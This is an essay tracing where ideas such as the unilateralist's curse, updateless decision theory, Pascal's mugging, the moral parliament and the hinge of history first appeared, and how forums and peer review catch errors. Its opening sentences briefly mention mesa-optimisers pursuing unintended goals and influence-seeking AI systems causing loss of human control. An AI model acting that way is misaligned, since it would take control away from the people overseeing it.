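Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Mesa-optimisation happens when training produces an AI system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the one its designers intended. Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes people gradually losing control as AI systems get better at hitting measurable targets that only roughly match what people want. It also describes a more sudden loss of control, in which systems that seek influence all fail at once.

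Only two of the twelve ideas seem to have appeared first in a refereed journal, and one of those, differential technological development, may also have been in Bostrom's 2001 draft. For most of the others, the author first released a draft or a post, and any refereed version came later.

### Ideas that FHI released as drafts

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He was already worried about this before FHI opened. His 2002 article mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every mouse. They quickly published the work.

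The unilateralist's curse is a related problem. Suppose several well-meaning people could each publish a dangerous discovery on their own. If they all follow their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the benefits will publish it, so dangerous discoveries get published more often than they should.

The idea of the unilateralist's curse was public by 2012, when Armstrong's FHI technical report *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (2012) appeared as an addendum to the main paper. That December, Sandberg's *Unilateralist* (2012) explained the results to the Extropians' mailing list with an example in which five people each receive a noisy estimate of how good an action would be. One person deciding alone loses about half as much through mistakes as five people who all act on their own estimates. If the five instead demand stronger evidence before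 acting, to allow for the danger that someone is too optimistic, they halve the loss again. A majority vote halves it once more, and sharing the actual estimates helps only slightly beyond that. Sandberg enjoyed finding that he intuitively disliked the paper's conclusion, which was to defer to the group.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, first appeared as a working paper in 2013. The journal *Social Epistemology* received a version in November 2014, and the refereed paper came out in 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In the 2013 draft, the authors conceded that their principle could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church. According to a critical forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the 2016 version leaves this out, along with most of the discussion of why acting alone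 has mattered in science. The authors may have been short of space, or a referee may have asked for the cut. People who read only the refereed version miss a good objection that the authors had raised against themselves.

Bostrom put the vulnerable world hypothesis on his website in 2018. Roughly, it is the view that at some level of technology, civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless people take extraordinary precautions. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives the example of home biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions. A LessWrong user soon announced the paper in a post, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, listing its headings and asking what others thought because the user had no time to read it all. *Global Policy* published the journal version in 2019.

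The EA Forum dates the idea to 2019 but adds that others had suggested it less precisely. Bertrand Russell arguably did so in a 1945 House of Lords speech about the atomic bombs. Whether Russell or FHI gets the credit depends on whether a rough statement is enough or a definition is required.

### Updateless decision theory

Dai published updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from August 2009. Yudkowsky had his own theory but seemed unlikely to publish it soon, so Dai combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with a few new ones.

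The theory treats an agent as a program and evaluates each possible answer by what would follow if the program gave it wherever anyone ran or predicted the program. One test case is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong that March. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads, although both would have recommended agreeing to pay before the toss.

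Under Dai's theory, you compare the two policies across both results of the toss. If you start with $100 and always pay, you end up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If you always refuse, you have $100 either way. So you should pay, even after seeing the coin land heads.

LessWrong clearly contributed, since Dai drew on other people's ideas from the site. But Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* includes an email that Dai sent to a mailing list about theories of everything in March 2006, almost three years before LessWrong opened. Dai later called the email an early version of the theory. Dai had been posting to similar lists since 1994, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Open discussion of some sort seems to have mattered more than LessWrong in particular.

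The timeline also mentions that Christopher Meacham, a philosopher writing for an academic journal, proposed a similar procedure in 2010. If he reached the idea independently, as seems likely, academic philosophy produced something close to Dai's theory within about a year, and the forum may have mattered less than Dai thought.

### Pascal's mugging

On 19 October 2007, Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's mugging*, described on Overcoming Bias a problem that he had been unable to solve.

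Yudkowsky was thinking about an AI that uses Solomonoff induction, a mathematical form of Occam's razor (the rule that simpler explanations are more likely). Before any evidence, the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. This is a problem because a very short program can describe a very large number. In the notation that *Pascal's Mugging* uses, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again.

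A stranger asks you for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. You don't believe this, but suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a world in which it is true. Its probability is then 1 in 2^1000, or about 1 in 10^301. The expected number of deaths is therefore about 3^^^^3 divided by 10^301, and 3^^^^3 is so large that the division barely changes it. An agent that simply maximises expected value should hand over the money.

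The name comes from Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. Critics usually reply that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward only atheists, and that these infinite rewards cancel out. Yudkowsky's numbers are huge but finite, so they would have to cancel exactly. If they didn't, the tiny difference left over would determine everything the AI did.

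A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI would do whatever its code implied. Yudkowsky considered a rule that made hypotheses less likely if they needed a great deal of computation. But real galaxies need far more computation than lights painted on a backdrop, so the rule would favour the backdrop. He had discussed a variant with three friends in the summer of 2006 and still had no answer, so he offered the problem to any analytic philosophers reading the blog. One reader thought that whoever made up the biggest number could control anyone who took such threats seriously, which is a good reason to want a solution but doesn't provide one.

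Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue, appeared in the journal *Analysis* in July 2009. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to come back the next day with ten times what is in Pascal's wallet. Pascal gives him perhaps a one in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal replies that the mugger is even less likely to pay such a large sum.

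The mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Only after hearing this, the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for the wallet. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the expected gain is 100 days, less the one he gives up. Pascal finds no flaw in this and hands over his wallet.

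Yudkowsky's version depends on a formal rule under which the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. In Bostrom's version, the mugger gets Pascal to commit to a probability before he hears the offer, and Pascal would have done better to insist on hearing it first. Bostrom also made the other assumptions explicit. Pascal values each happy day as much as the last, without limit, and he doesn't mind risk or delay. This makes the dialogue more useful to a philosopher who wants to know which assumption to give up. But Bostrom left out AI, which had prompted Yudkowsky's worry.

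Bostrom wrote in a footnote to his article on Pascal's mugging that various people had recently discussed such scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky had named the problem. The EA Forum credits Yudkowsky with both the thought experiment and the name. Academic philosophers tend to start from Bostrom's article. For example, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story by adding a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations.

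This idea appeared on a blog and arguably gained respectability through a journal, but it also had ties to formal institutes. Yudkowsky worked for an independent institute, and the blog was a project of a university institute.

### The parliamentary model

The parliamentary model moved in the opposite direction, from an institute to a blog. It is a way of making decisions when you don't know which moral theory is correct. Someone unsure whether it will rain can weigh each outcome by its probability. This is much harder with moral theories, because some are incompatible with that kind of weighing and the others measure different things. Suppose an action adds five units to total happiness but lowers the average by two, perhaps by creating a person who is happy but less so than everyone else. Someone torn between maximising the total and maximising the average has no obvious way to compare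 the five with the two.

*Moral uncertainty* (2009), which Bostrom posted on Overcoming Bias on New Year's Day, suggests imagining a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. For example, someone who gives 90% probability to egoism and 10% to a theory that aims at the greatest total happiness would live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to research on existential risk. The delegates for total happiness would give up their influence over nearly everything else to get that research funded.

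Bostrom added a trick to stop the majority from ignoring everyone else. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so every vote is worth bargaining for. In reality, the parliament always takes the most popular option, because leaving a moral decision to chance would be risky.

He described all this as a kind of metaphor, said that he was writing a paper with Toby Ord, and asked for better ideas. The post got 71 comments and was the main source for years. A LessWrong post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers to work out a formal version together, as groups of mathematicians sometimes solve problems in public. This doesn't seem to have led to a paper. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (2019), richard_ngo was surprised to find none and reported that Bostrom's post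 was still the most cited source.

FHI published a full account in a technical report, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which dates Bostrom's original suggestion to 2006. The report shows why the older methods are unsatisfactory with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% to one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork.

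If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pork pie, even though she thinks there is a 60% chance that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither method considers how much is at stake under each theory. If Kira weighs the stakes as well, she probably orders the curry. But then a theory she thinks is almost certainly false can determine her choice if the stakes under it are enormous, as in Pascal's mugging.

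In a parliament, an unlikely theory gets few delegates no matter what it claims, but it can still win on the issues it cares about most. Delegates who think only human welfare matters might give up the pork pie, which makes little difference to Kira, in exchange for votes on something more important to them. Newberry and Ord prefer a system in which each option's chance of winning actually matches its share of the vote. They admit they haven't fully specified the model and that every voting system has some theoretical defect.

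*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, seems to be the first refereed paper devoted to the moral parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought earlier accounts left it largely unclear how such a parliament would behave, and they used bargaining theory to specify its behavior. Both had worked at Oxford, as had Newberry and Ord. People at institutes thought of the idea and later did nearly all the detailed work on it, though the blog made it famous.

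### FHI's list of concepts

Sandberg lists twelve basic concepts that he says were "originally invented at FHI" and have since become commonplace, and he adds that there are many more in technical AI safety. But several of the twelve are older than FHI, which opened in 2005.

Existential risk and differential technological development appear in Bostrom's 2002 article, and Sandberg acknowledges the source of the latter in a footnote. Astronomical waste appears in a 2003 article. Sandberg also lists the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, and cites a 2006 paper for it, but Bostrom had already described one in the appendix to his 2002 article.

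Two more attributions to FHI are doubtful. Exploratory engineering uses known physics to work out what future machines could do. Sandberg says Drexler pioneered it at FHI, but Drexler was using the phrase in his work on nanotechnology in the early 1990s, long before he joined. Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's workings into a computer. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a roadmap the next year, which did a lot to advance the subject. But people had discussed "uploading" minds for years before that, including Bostrom in 2002.

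FHI has a better claim to the other six ideas: information hazards, the unilateralist's curse, crucial considerations, macrostrategy (the study of how present actions affect the very long term), grand futures (how much a civilisation could eventually achieve) and structured transparency (letting people use information without seeing all of it). Sandberg could have added the parliamentary model, which he describes elsewhere in his report. It has a better claim to be on the list than existential risk does.

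Perhaps Sandberg was using "FHI" loosely, to mean the people who worked there. The institute did help spread the older ideas. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. But Bostrom had several of the most famous ideas before he had an institute, and they probably helped him get it. This matters for anyone who hopes to produce similar ideas by funding a similar institute.

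### How far the twelve cases can be trusted

The table deliberately includes well-known examples from journals, forums and institutes, so counting the rows won't show which setting works best. All twelve examples are successes. Nobody knows how many forum posts and working papers contained strategic ideas that were never taken up, so we can't compare success rates.

Eleven of the 12 ideas came from people supported by a university, an institute or a company, including four of the five ideas that first appeared on a forum or blog. Dai's is the exception. So forums published important work, but other organizations usually paid for it. This may partly reflect who becomes well known, since people with a salary and colleagues find it easier to develop an idea and keep promoting it.

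It is also unclear what these authors would have done elsewhere. Bostrom used a non-profit's website, a blog, his own site and several journals, and he might have had much the same ideas with only one of them. Yudkowsky might never have written a paper about Pascal's mugging, but he could have sent the problem to a mailing list. Of the twelve cases, only Meacham's work provides evidence of what happened when someone tackled much the same problem in a different setting, though the two theories are not identical.

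The closest thing to a large, systematic study of where these ideas first appeared is probably one from 2022 by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, who collected alignment research from arXiv and the Alignment Forum and used software to sort it by topic. They found that the field was growing quickly and had several subfields, each with its own prominent researchers and ways of communicating. Their data helps show where people publish on a topic once it exists, but not who thought of an idea first or whether a paper started as a forum post.

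To find out where strategic ideas first appeared, someone would have to take a random sample of them, including forgotten ones, and trace each back through papers, posts and mailing lists. They would still miss anything that stayed in private documents, as some of FHI's work did.

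## How long ideas take to appear and to be answered

Three delays are worth measuring: the time from private draft to public text, the time until somebody publishes a serious criticism, and the time until the author publishes a corrected version. The first matters because outsiders can't criticise an idea while it stays in a private document. Forums clearly shorten the wait for a public text, but it is less obvious that they shorten the wait for a correction. The debate about whether people now live at the "hinge of history" is a good test, because most of it took place in public and it went from a forum post to a journal.

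### The hinge of history

The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. If people survived them, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. William MacAskill turned this into a practical question for donors. He called a time influential if spending money directly at that time does a lot of expected good. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so a donor who cares about the distant future needs a strong reason to spend it now, such as the present being unusually influential.

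On 3 September 2019 MacAskill posted *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* on the EA Forum. He allowed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the chance that it is this one is 1 in a million. Even if only the first tenth of those centuries are candidates, the chance is 1 in 100,000. To raise that to 1 in 10, someone would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely if this century is the most influential than if it is not. MacAskill thought the informal arguments about AI and extinction were far weaker than that. He settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up and very unstable".

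Toby Ord replied in the thread that MacAskill had started from the wrong probability. Extinction, or a permanent lock-in of one set of values, can happen only once, so early centuries deserve more weight. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002. Counting lifetimes instead of centuries raises the chance for this century to about 5%, or 2.5% under a variant of the rule, because roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Fairly ordinary evidence could then push it above 10%.

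MacAskill objected that, by the same rule, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord answered that he would use the rule mainly for events that prevent later ones. He also admitted that its simplest version predicts such an event would almost certainly have happened already, which is a serious problem for it.

MacAskill and Ord didn't agree, but they found out what they disagreed about. MacAskill said he would have guessed beforehand that others simply found the arguments about AI and extinction more convincing than he did. Ord had already told him that the starting probability was wrong, but MacAskill seems to have taken in the point only after a written argument and reply.

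Another reader, William Kiely, found a plain mistake. MacAskill had given this century a 1 in a million chance, but his calculation allowed for up to 10 billion centuries. If each century had the same chance, the probabilities would add up to 1,000,000%. MacAskill conceded that he had "messed up this bit" and proposed assuming a very large future population, since those futures matter most to a longtermist. Kiely replied that a future might be small only because people failed to prevent a catastrophe, in which case their choices mattered enormously.

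The debate also reached Vox, which published an article on the question 23 days after the post, according to the bibliography in the EA Forum's *hinge of history*. The first correction took about six months. In March 2020, MacAskill added a note to the post saying that he had stated the starting probability wrongly.

### What the later versions added

The formal versions took much longer.

| Date | What appeared | Time since the post |
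|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | MacAskill's GPI working paper | 1 year |
| 2022 | MacAskill's chapter in an Oxford University Press book | More than 2 years |
| August 2022 | Mogensen's reply, as a GPI working paper | Almost 3 years |
| 2024 | Mogensen's reply in the journal *Analysis* | More than 4 years |

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) replaces the claim about centuries with the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the starting chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. This version avoids the arithmetical mistake that Kiely found, but does so by assuming the large future that Kiely had questioned.

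MacAskill credited another forum commenter, Greg Lewis, with the objection that donors need to compare the present only with times to which they can pass money on. He therefore added a weaker claim about the next 1,000 years, and argued against that too. He also explained more carefully why later donors' knowledge matters. If a donor has a 60% chance of spending some money well and their successor will have an 80% chance, the donor should pass the money on, even if waiting reduces the good it could do by up to a fifth.

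The book version lost some useful material. MacAskill dropped an argument about computer simulations and the exchange over starting probabilities, which he told forum readers they could find in the comments. People who know only the book miss Ord's objection, arguably the most serious one. A forum critic regretted in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* that MacAskill hadn't really given numbers for his probabilities before and after considering the evidence, though his 2019 post had at least given a rough final range.

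Andreas Mogensen, a colleague of MacAskill's at GPI, replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) that MacAskill was discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would therefore have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

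Mogensen considered an obvious repair, which is to claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, but the starting probability is then no longer tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that either 10 or 1,000 people will ever live, with equal probability. Your chance of being the most influential is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 1,000 in the large one, so the average is about 1 in 20, almost all of it from the small world. Dividing 1 by the expected number of people, 505, would wrongly give 1 in 505. Likewise, if there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000, which is still low but more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure.

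MacAskill also argued that influence has grown through history as people have learned more, so it will probably keep growing. Mogensen answered that a donor has to compare spending with investing at the same moment. If the good people can do through each has risen equally, the trend is no reason to wait. He also found it unclear what counts as investing. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting more altruists, but seems to treat other lasting changes to people's values as direct spending.

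Much of this had already appeared on the forum in rougher form. Mogensen credited Kiely with similar points about the probabilities, and Kiely had already objected to assuming a large future. In the original thread, Carl Shulman had also distinguished which period is most influential from whether influence is falling faster than investments grow, though only in a parenthesis. Mogensen's paper is much easier to follow than the thread, and it develops the objections properly. Formal review also contributed something, since Mogensen thanked an anonymous referee and a colleague for a way to resolve two apparent contradictions in how MacAskill judged people in the past.

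A correction to the chapter itself is hard to find. The Global Priorities Institute's closing list includes Mogensen's reply but no answer from MacAskill. It also includes a plain-language summary of the chapter, but not one of the reply. The institute's *Summary* concludes that the case for investing "remains strong", which is the claim Mogensen disputed.

### What working papers speed up

Once written, a working paper reaches readers almost as fast as a forum post does, although administration can delay the research itself, as with the FHI grant that took 308 emails. But nobody has to respond to a working paper. MacAskill's paper was public for almost two years before Mogensen released a formal reply, which addressed the published chapter.

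Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism" got a faster response. GPI released it as a working paper in 2019. By November 2020, several podcast episodes had discussed it, though both authors' websites still listed it as a draft. That month the essay *against longtermism* attacked it, arguing that someone could adjust the numbers and use its reasoning to take money away from any charitable cause. GPI released another version in June 2021, but the Oxford University Press book containing the paper did not appear until 2025.

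Readers had the argument about six years before the final version appeared, and critics also responded before then. But the text they were criticising could still change, and much of the early discussion took place on blogs and podcasts, where later readers of the book may never look.

Other papers had not reached the final stage when GPI closed. Its closing list still has "Existential Risk and Growth", by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, as a working paper from 2024, and Mogensen's "Doomsday Rings Twice" as one from 2019. The list doesn't show whether journals had rejected these papers, were still considering them, or had never received them. The working-paper label shows when the text became available, but very little about how much criticism it has survived.

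### How long review takes

Machine learning conferences are quick by academic standards, but even the fastest take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and spoke to Transformer. Philosophy can be much slower. Mogensen's *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, a reply of only nine pages in *Analysis*, appeared on the EA Forum as a forthcoming article in August 2023, about a year after the working paper. The working paper's acknowledgements already included a referee, so review had probably begun before August 2022. The unilateralist's curse paper took between one and two years to go from submission to publication in *Social Epistemology*.

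A journal's review time also understates the wait, because authors normally submit to one journal at a time and start again after a rejection. If every suitable journal took four months to decide and accepted one paper in five, an author who kept trying would need five attempts on average, which would take 20 months. A low acceptance rate can therefore delay a good paper even if every editor is prompt.

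The AI Alignment Forum's three-day limit for deciding on submissions is about a thirtieth of the time that Hobbhahn gives for a fast conference. The administrators only decide whether a post suits the forum's readers, and nobody has to check its argument in that time. They can consider the reaction on LessWrong, where the post is already public, and they accept that they will sometimes reject good work to keep the standard high. The Alignment Journal's reviewers do have to check the argument, so its goal of publishing about a month after submission is a better comparison with a conference.

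### Whether fast AI progress makes speed more important

Hobbhahn thinks three months at the frontier of AI is like three years anywhere else. This is persuasive for experiments, since the newest model may be outdated by the time a conference accepts a paper about how it behaves.

Preprints solve part of this problem. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. A slow conference therefore delays the referees' verdict much more than it delays access to the results.

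The argument applies differently to strategic ideas. Ord's objection about starting probabilities was as good in 2024 as in 2019, because it didn't depend on any particular AI system. But donors had to decide whether to spend money now or save it, and one who waited for the journal exchange would have waited more than four years. If AI is about to change everything, that may have been much of the time available. For this kind of question, it seems reasonable to act on the forum debate and change course if the slower work reveals a mistake.

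One objection to fast discussion is that it rewards whatever is topical. Gleave pointed out that researchers have less reason to submit to conferences if their influence depends on "how many Twitter likes you get", and Cheng found that drama drew the most activity on the EA Forum. But good posts can last. More than 50 later posts and comments link to MacAskill's post, some as late as 2023, and one commenter apologised for reviving an old thread before proposing another starting probability.

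Publishing quickly can also waste time if researchers repeat existing work. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models function internally, take too little notice of mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Referees are supposed to catch this, but they aren't always careful, even when review is slow. Overworked computer scientists have used ChatGPT to write their referee reports often enough that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has condemned the practice.

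The more serious objection is that forum users tend to leave old errors uncorrected. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill wrote that even a few decades ago an altruist concerned with the long term would not have thought of risks from AI. Shulman pointed out that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and others had discussed these risks when the field of AI was beginning. MacAskill agreed that his claim was "probably just wrong". Although he could have edited the post in a minute, which isn't possible with a printed chapter, the claim was still there years later, with his concession far below it in the comments.

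In late 2021, a newcomer took the reading list in the AI Alignment Forum's guide literally, started with the first item and found it a confusing introduction. Others later agreed that the list had become even more outdated and left out whole areas of research. About a year and a half after the guide came out, someone responsible for it replied that they had been meaning to update it but hadn't yet.

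## Which process catches more errors

William Kiely found the mistake in MacAskill's probabilities because he happened to read the post closely and do the sum. A journal would have asked two or three referees to read it, though they might have missed the mistake. Researchers have run good experiments on how often referees notice errors and on how voters influence one another. None of them used strategic ideas, and nobody seems to have given forum readers and referees the same flawed text to see who finds more errors.

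### How forums filter posts

Readers do most of the filtering on a forum by voting, since posts with more karma stay visible for longer. According to a table by jimrandomh and other LessWrong users, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new member and two from a member with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth one point from a new member, six at 1,000 karma, 10 at 25,000 and the maximum of 16 at 500,000.

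Suppose 25 newcomers give a post ordinary upvotes, which adds 25 points. Three members with 25,000 karma each think the argument is wrong and cast strong downvotes, which removes 30. The post ends up at −5, although voters favoured it by 25 to 3. If the three had used ordinary downvotes, they would have removed only six points and left it at 19.

This is useful if the three have seen a mistake that the newcomers missed. But karma doesn't show what a member knows about. Someone who earned it with posts on decision theory has an equally strong vote on a post about biology. One commenter on LessWrong's *vote strength* page remembered that the system had a different purpose, to stop a rush of new users from swamping the site and its culture. That is a reasonable aim, but the system also protects whatever existing members believe.

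EA Forum users have also argued about weighted voting. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user thought a strong upvote shouldn't be worth two points from a new user and eight from an established one. In threads about animal welfare, a couple of heavy downvotes could quickly bury a reasonable comment. Another user replied that weighted votes help keep moderation sustainable, and usually agreed with the result when a post fell below zero. A reader of *eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* was alarmed that insiders could have 16 times an outsider's voting power. The actual gap was about half that, because nobody on the EA Forum had enough karma to cast the strongest votes.

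Since 2022, LessWrong readers have also been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment. These agreement votes don't affect anyone's karma. A reader can therefore reward a well-argued comment and still mark it as wrong. Later readers can see that many people disagreed, but have to read the replies to find out why.

Moderators check the first posts of new LessWrong users before they appear. Once a user is approved, their later posts normally appear immediately. The AI Alignment Forum is stricter with outsiders, whose work needs the approval of a member or an administrator. If several members are already discussing a post on LessWrong, the administrators take this as a sign that it belongs on the Alignment Forum. Such discussion is good evidence that researchers find the post interesting, but they may be discussing it because it is wrong. The forum's members can post without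 review, whereas a journal normally sends even a famous author's paper to referees.

### How early votes affect later ones

Voters can see what earlier voters thought, so a high score may partly reflect who voted first. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on a news site where users voted on one another's comments. Over five months, they took about 101,000 new comments, randomly chose a few to receive a fake upvote or downvote, and left the rest alone.

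The first reader to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely than usual to upvote it, and these comments' final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect, because other readers tended to cancel them out. Readers were therefore better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which is worrying for anyone who uses votes to detect errors.

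The effect varied by topic, and people voting on news comments may be less careful than people voting on long essays. But each fake vote was worth only one point, while the first vote on a LessWrong post might be a strong one worth 10. Nobody seems to have tested whether a larger first vote sways later readers more, but a smaller effect would be surprising.

Referees usually write their reports without seeing each other's, so two reports that make the same criticism are better evidence than two upvotes.

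### The Annual Review

To address hasty voting, LessWrong has members vote on posts again in its Annual Review, which its guide describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". The site waits until posts are one to two years old so that the initial excitement has faded and flaws have had time to surface. Members cast preliminary votes for about two weeks, and posts with at least two votes advance to a month of discussion. Those that receive at least one written review then go to a final vote.

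LessWrong's final vote is quadratic. In the standard form of quadratic voting, each person gets a fixed number of points, and giving *n* votes to one item uses *n*² points. With 100 points, you could give 10 votes to one post or two votes each to 25 posts. Voters can therefore show that they care much more about some posts than others, but doing so leaves them much less influence over the rest. LessWrong then weights the result by each person's usual strong-vote power, so the votes of a member with 25,000 karma count twice as much as those of a member with 500.

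LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024. They nominated 671 of them, and 196 got at least one review and a positive vote total. The top 50, about 1% of the year's posts, went into the site's permanent collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, though only 135 of the voters cast six or more votes. Joe Carlsmith wrote the winning post and five others in the top 50.

This is a lot of attention to give to old posts, and few academic journals do anything similar. But a nominated post needs only one review, and authors can review their own work. One of the organisers named a self-review among the more interesting ones. The same organiser noted that voters disagreed most with Zack Davis's reviews, though at least one of them had influenced the organiser's own votes. Few other reviews had influenced those votes, and if this was typical, most people voted on what they already thought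 of a post.

Voters in the Annual Review judge which posts turned out to be most valuable, and a post can be valuable even if it is wrong, because it might introduce a useful question or provoke a better reply. The review probably tests lasting appeal fairly well, but it tests truth only when a reviewer checks the argument.

The LessWrong team once hoped that the site's review process might do more for technical work. *Review AI Alignment posts*, published by a team member in January 2023, encouraged alignment researchers who wanted better review to try the process on posts from 2021. It named Rohin Shah as one of the people who had wanted more review. Shah replied that this gave a misleading impression of a mixed view.

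Shah had often complained that alignment research was conceptually confused or made claims without arguing for them. But Shah thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. Shah also expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Useful reviewers examine the details and tell readers whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks. Commenters on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum rarely did this well, and Shah thought they typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge a paper's details.

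Someone objected that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than the author, only different ones. Shah agreed, and accepted that the original comment had overstated the point, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Shah did give paper authors detailed feedback in private. Doing it in public might take 10 times as much work, because the reviews would have to make sense to people with very different backgrounds.

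Another participant suggested that detailed reviews are most useful soon after publication, and broader judgements two years later. This seems right, and is a good reason not to treat the Annual Review as a substitute for refereeing. Other researchers may have spent a year building on a mistake by the time the Review starts.

A more hostile commenter thought that most people who upvote posts haven't read past the title. This person wanted the Alignment Forum to rank work by structured reviews and by how often later posts linked to it, and complained that research posts cited little or no earlier work. Forum readers seem especially likely to overlook errors like missing references, because they have often read the same things as the author.

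### How many errors referees find

The most direct evidence about referees comes from medical journals whose editors deliberately sent them flawed papers. William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an invented study of a migraine drug with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones, and reported the results in 1998. The 203 people who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice that the study's results didn't support its conclusions.

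In a *BMJ* trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors added. The reviewers found about three of the nine in each paper on average, and short training courses made little difference.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues had used a similar method at the same journal in 1998 to test whether anonymity matters. They added eight weaknesses to a paper and asked randomly chosen reviewers to sign their reports. Reviewers commented on only two of the weaknesses on average, and those who signed did no better or worse than the rest. The trial gives little support to Dai's expectation that critics would be more careful under their own names, or to Thorstad's that they would be more frank when anonymous. However, signing a report on a medical paper is much less risky than criticising a major funder in public.

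Peer review probably catches more errors than these results suggest, because journals use more than one referee. If each of three referees has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that at least one notices it is about 66%. Ten casual readers with a 10% chance each would do about as well, at 65%, as would 100 readers with a 1% chance each, at 63%. A popular forum post can therefore get as much checking as a refereed paper even if its readers are much less careful, but an unpopular post can't. Every paper under review gets referees, however few people find it interesting.

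The calculation also assumes that readers miss different errors. If all 100 tend to miss the same ones, together they may catch few more than one reader would.

Referees also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with roughly three-quarters if both had chosen at random. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the other committee had chosen them.

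Two of the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. The reviewers' scores were related to later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. For catching errors, recognising poor papers is the more useful skill.

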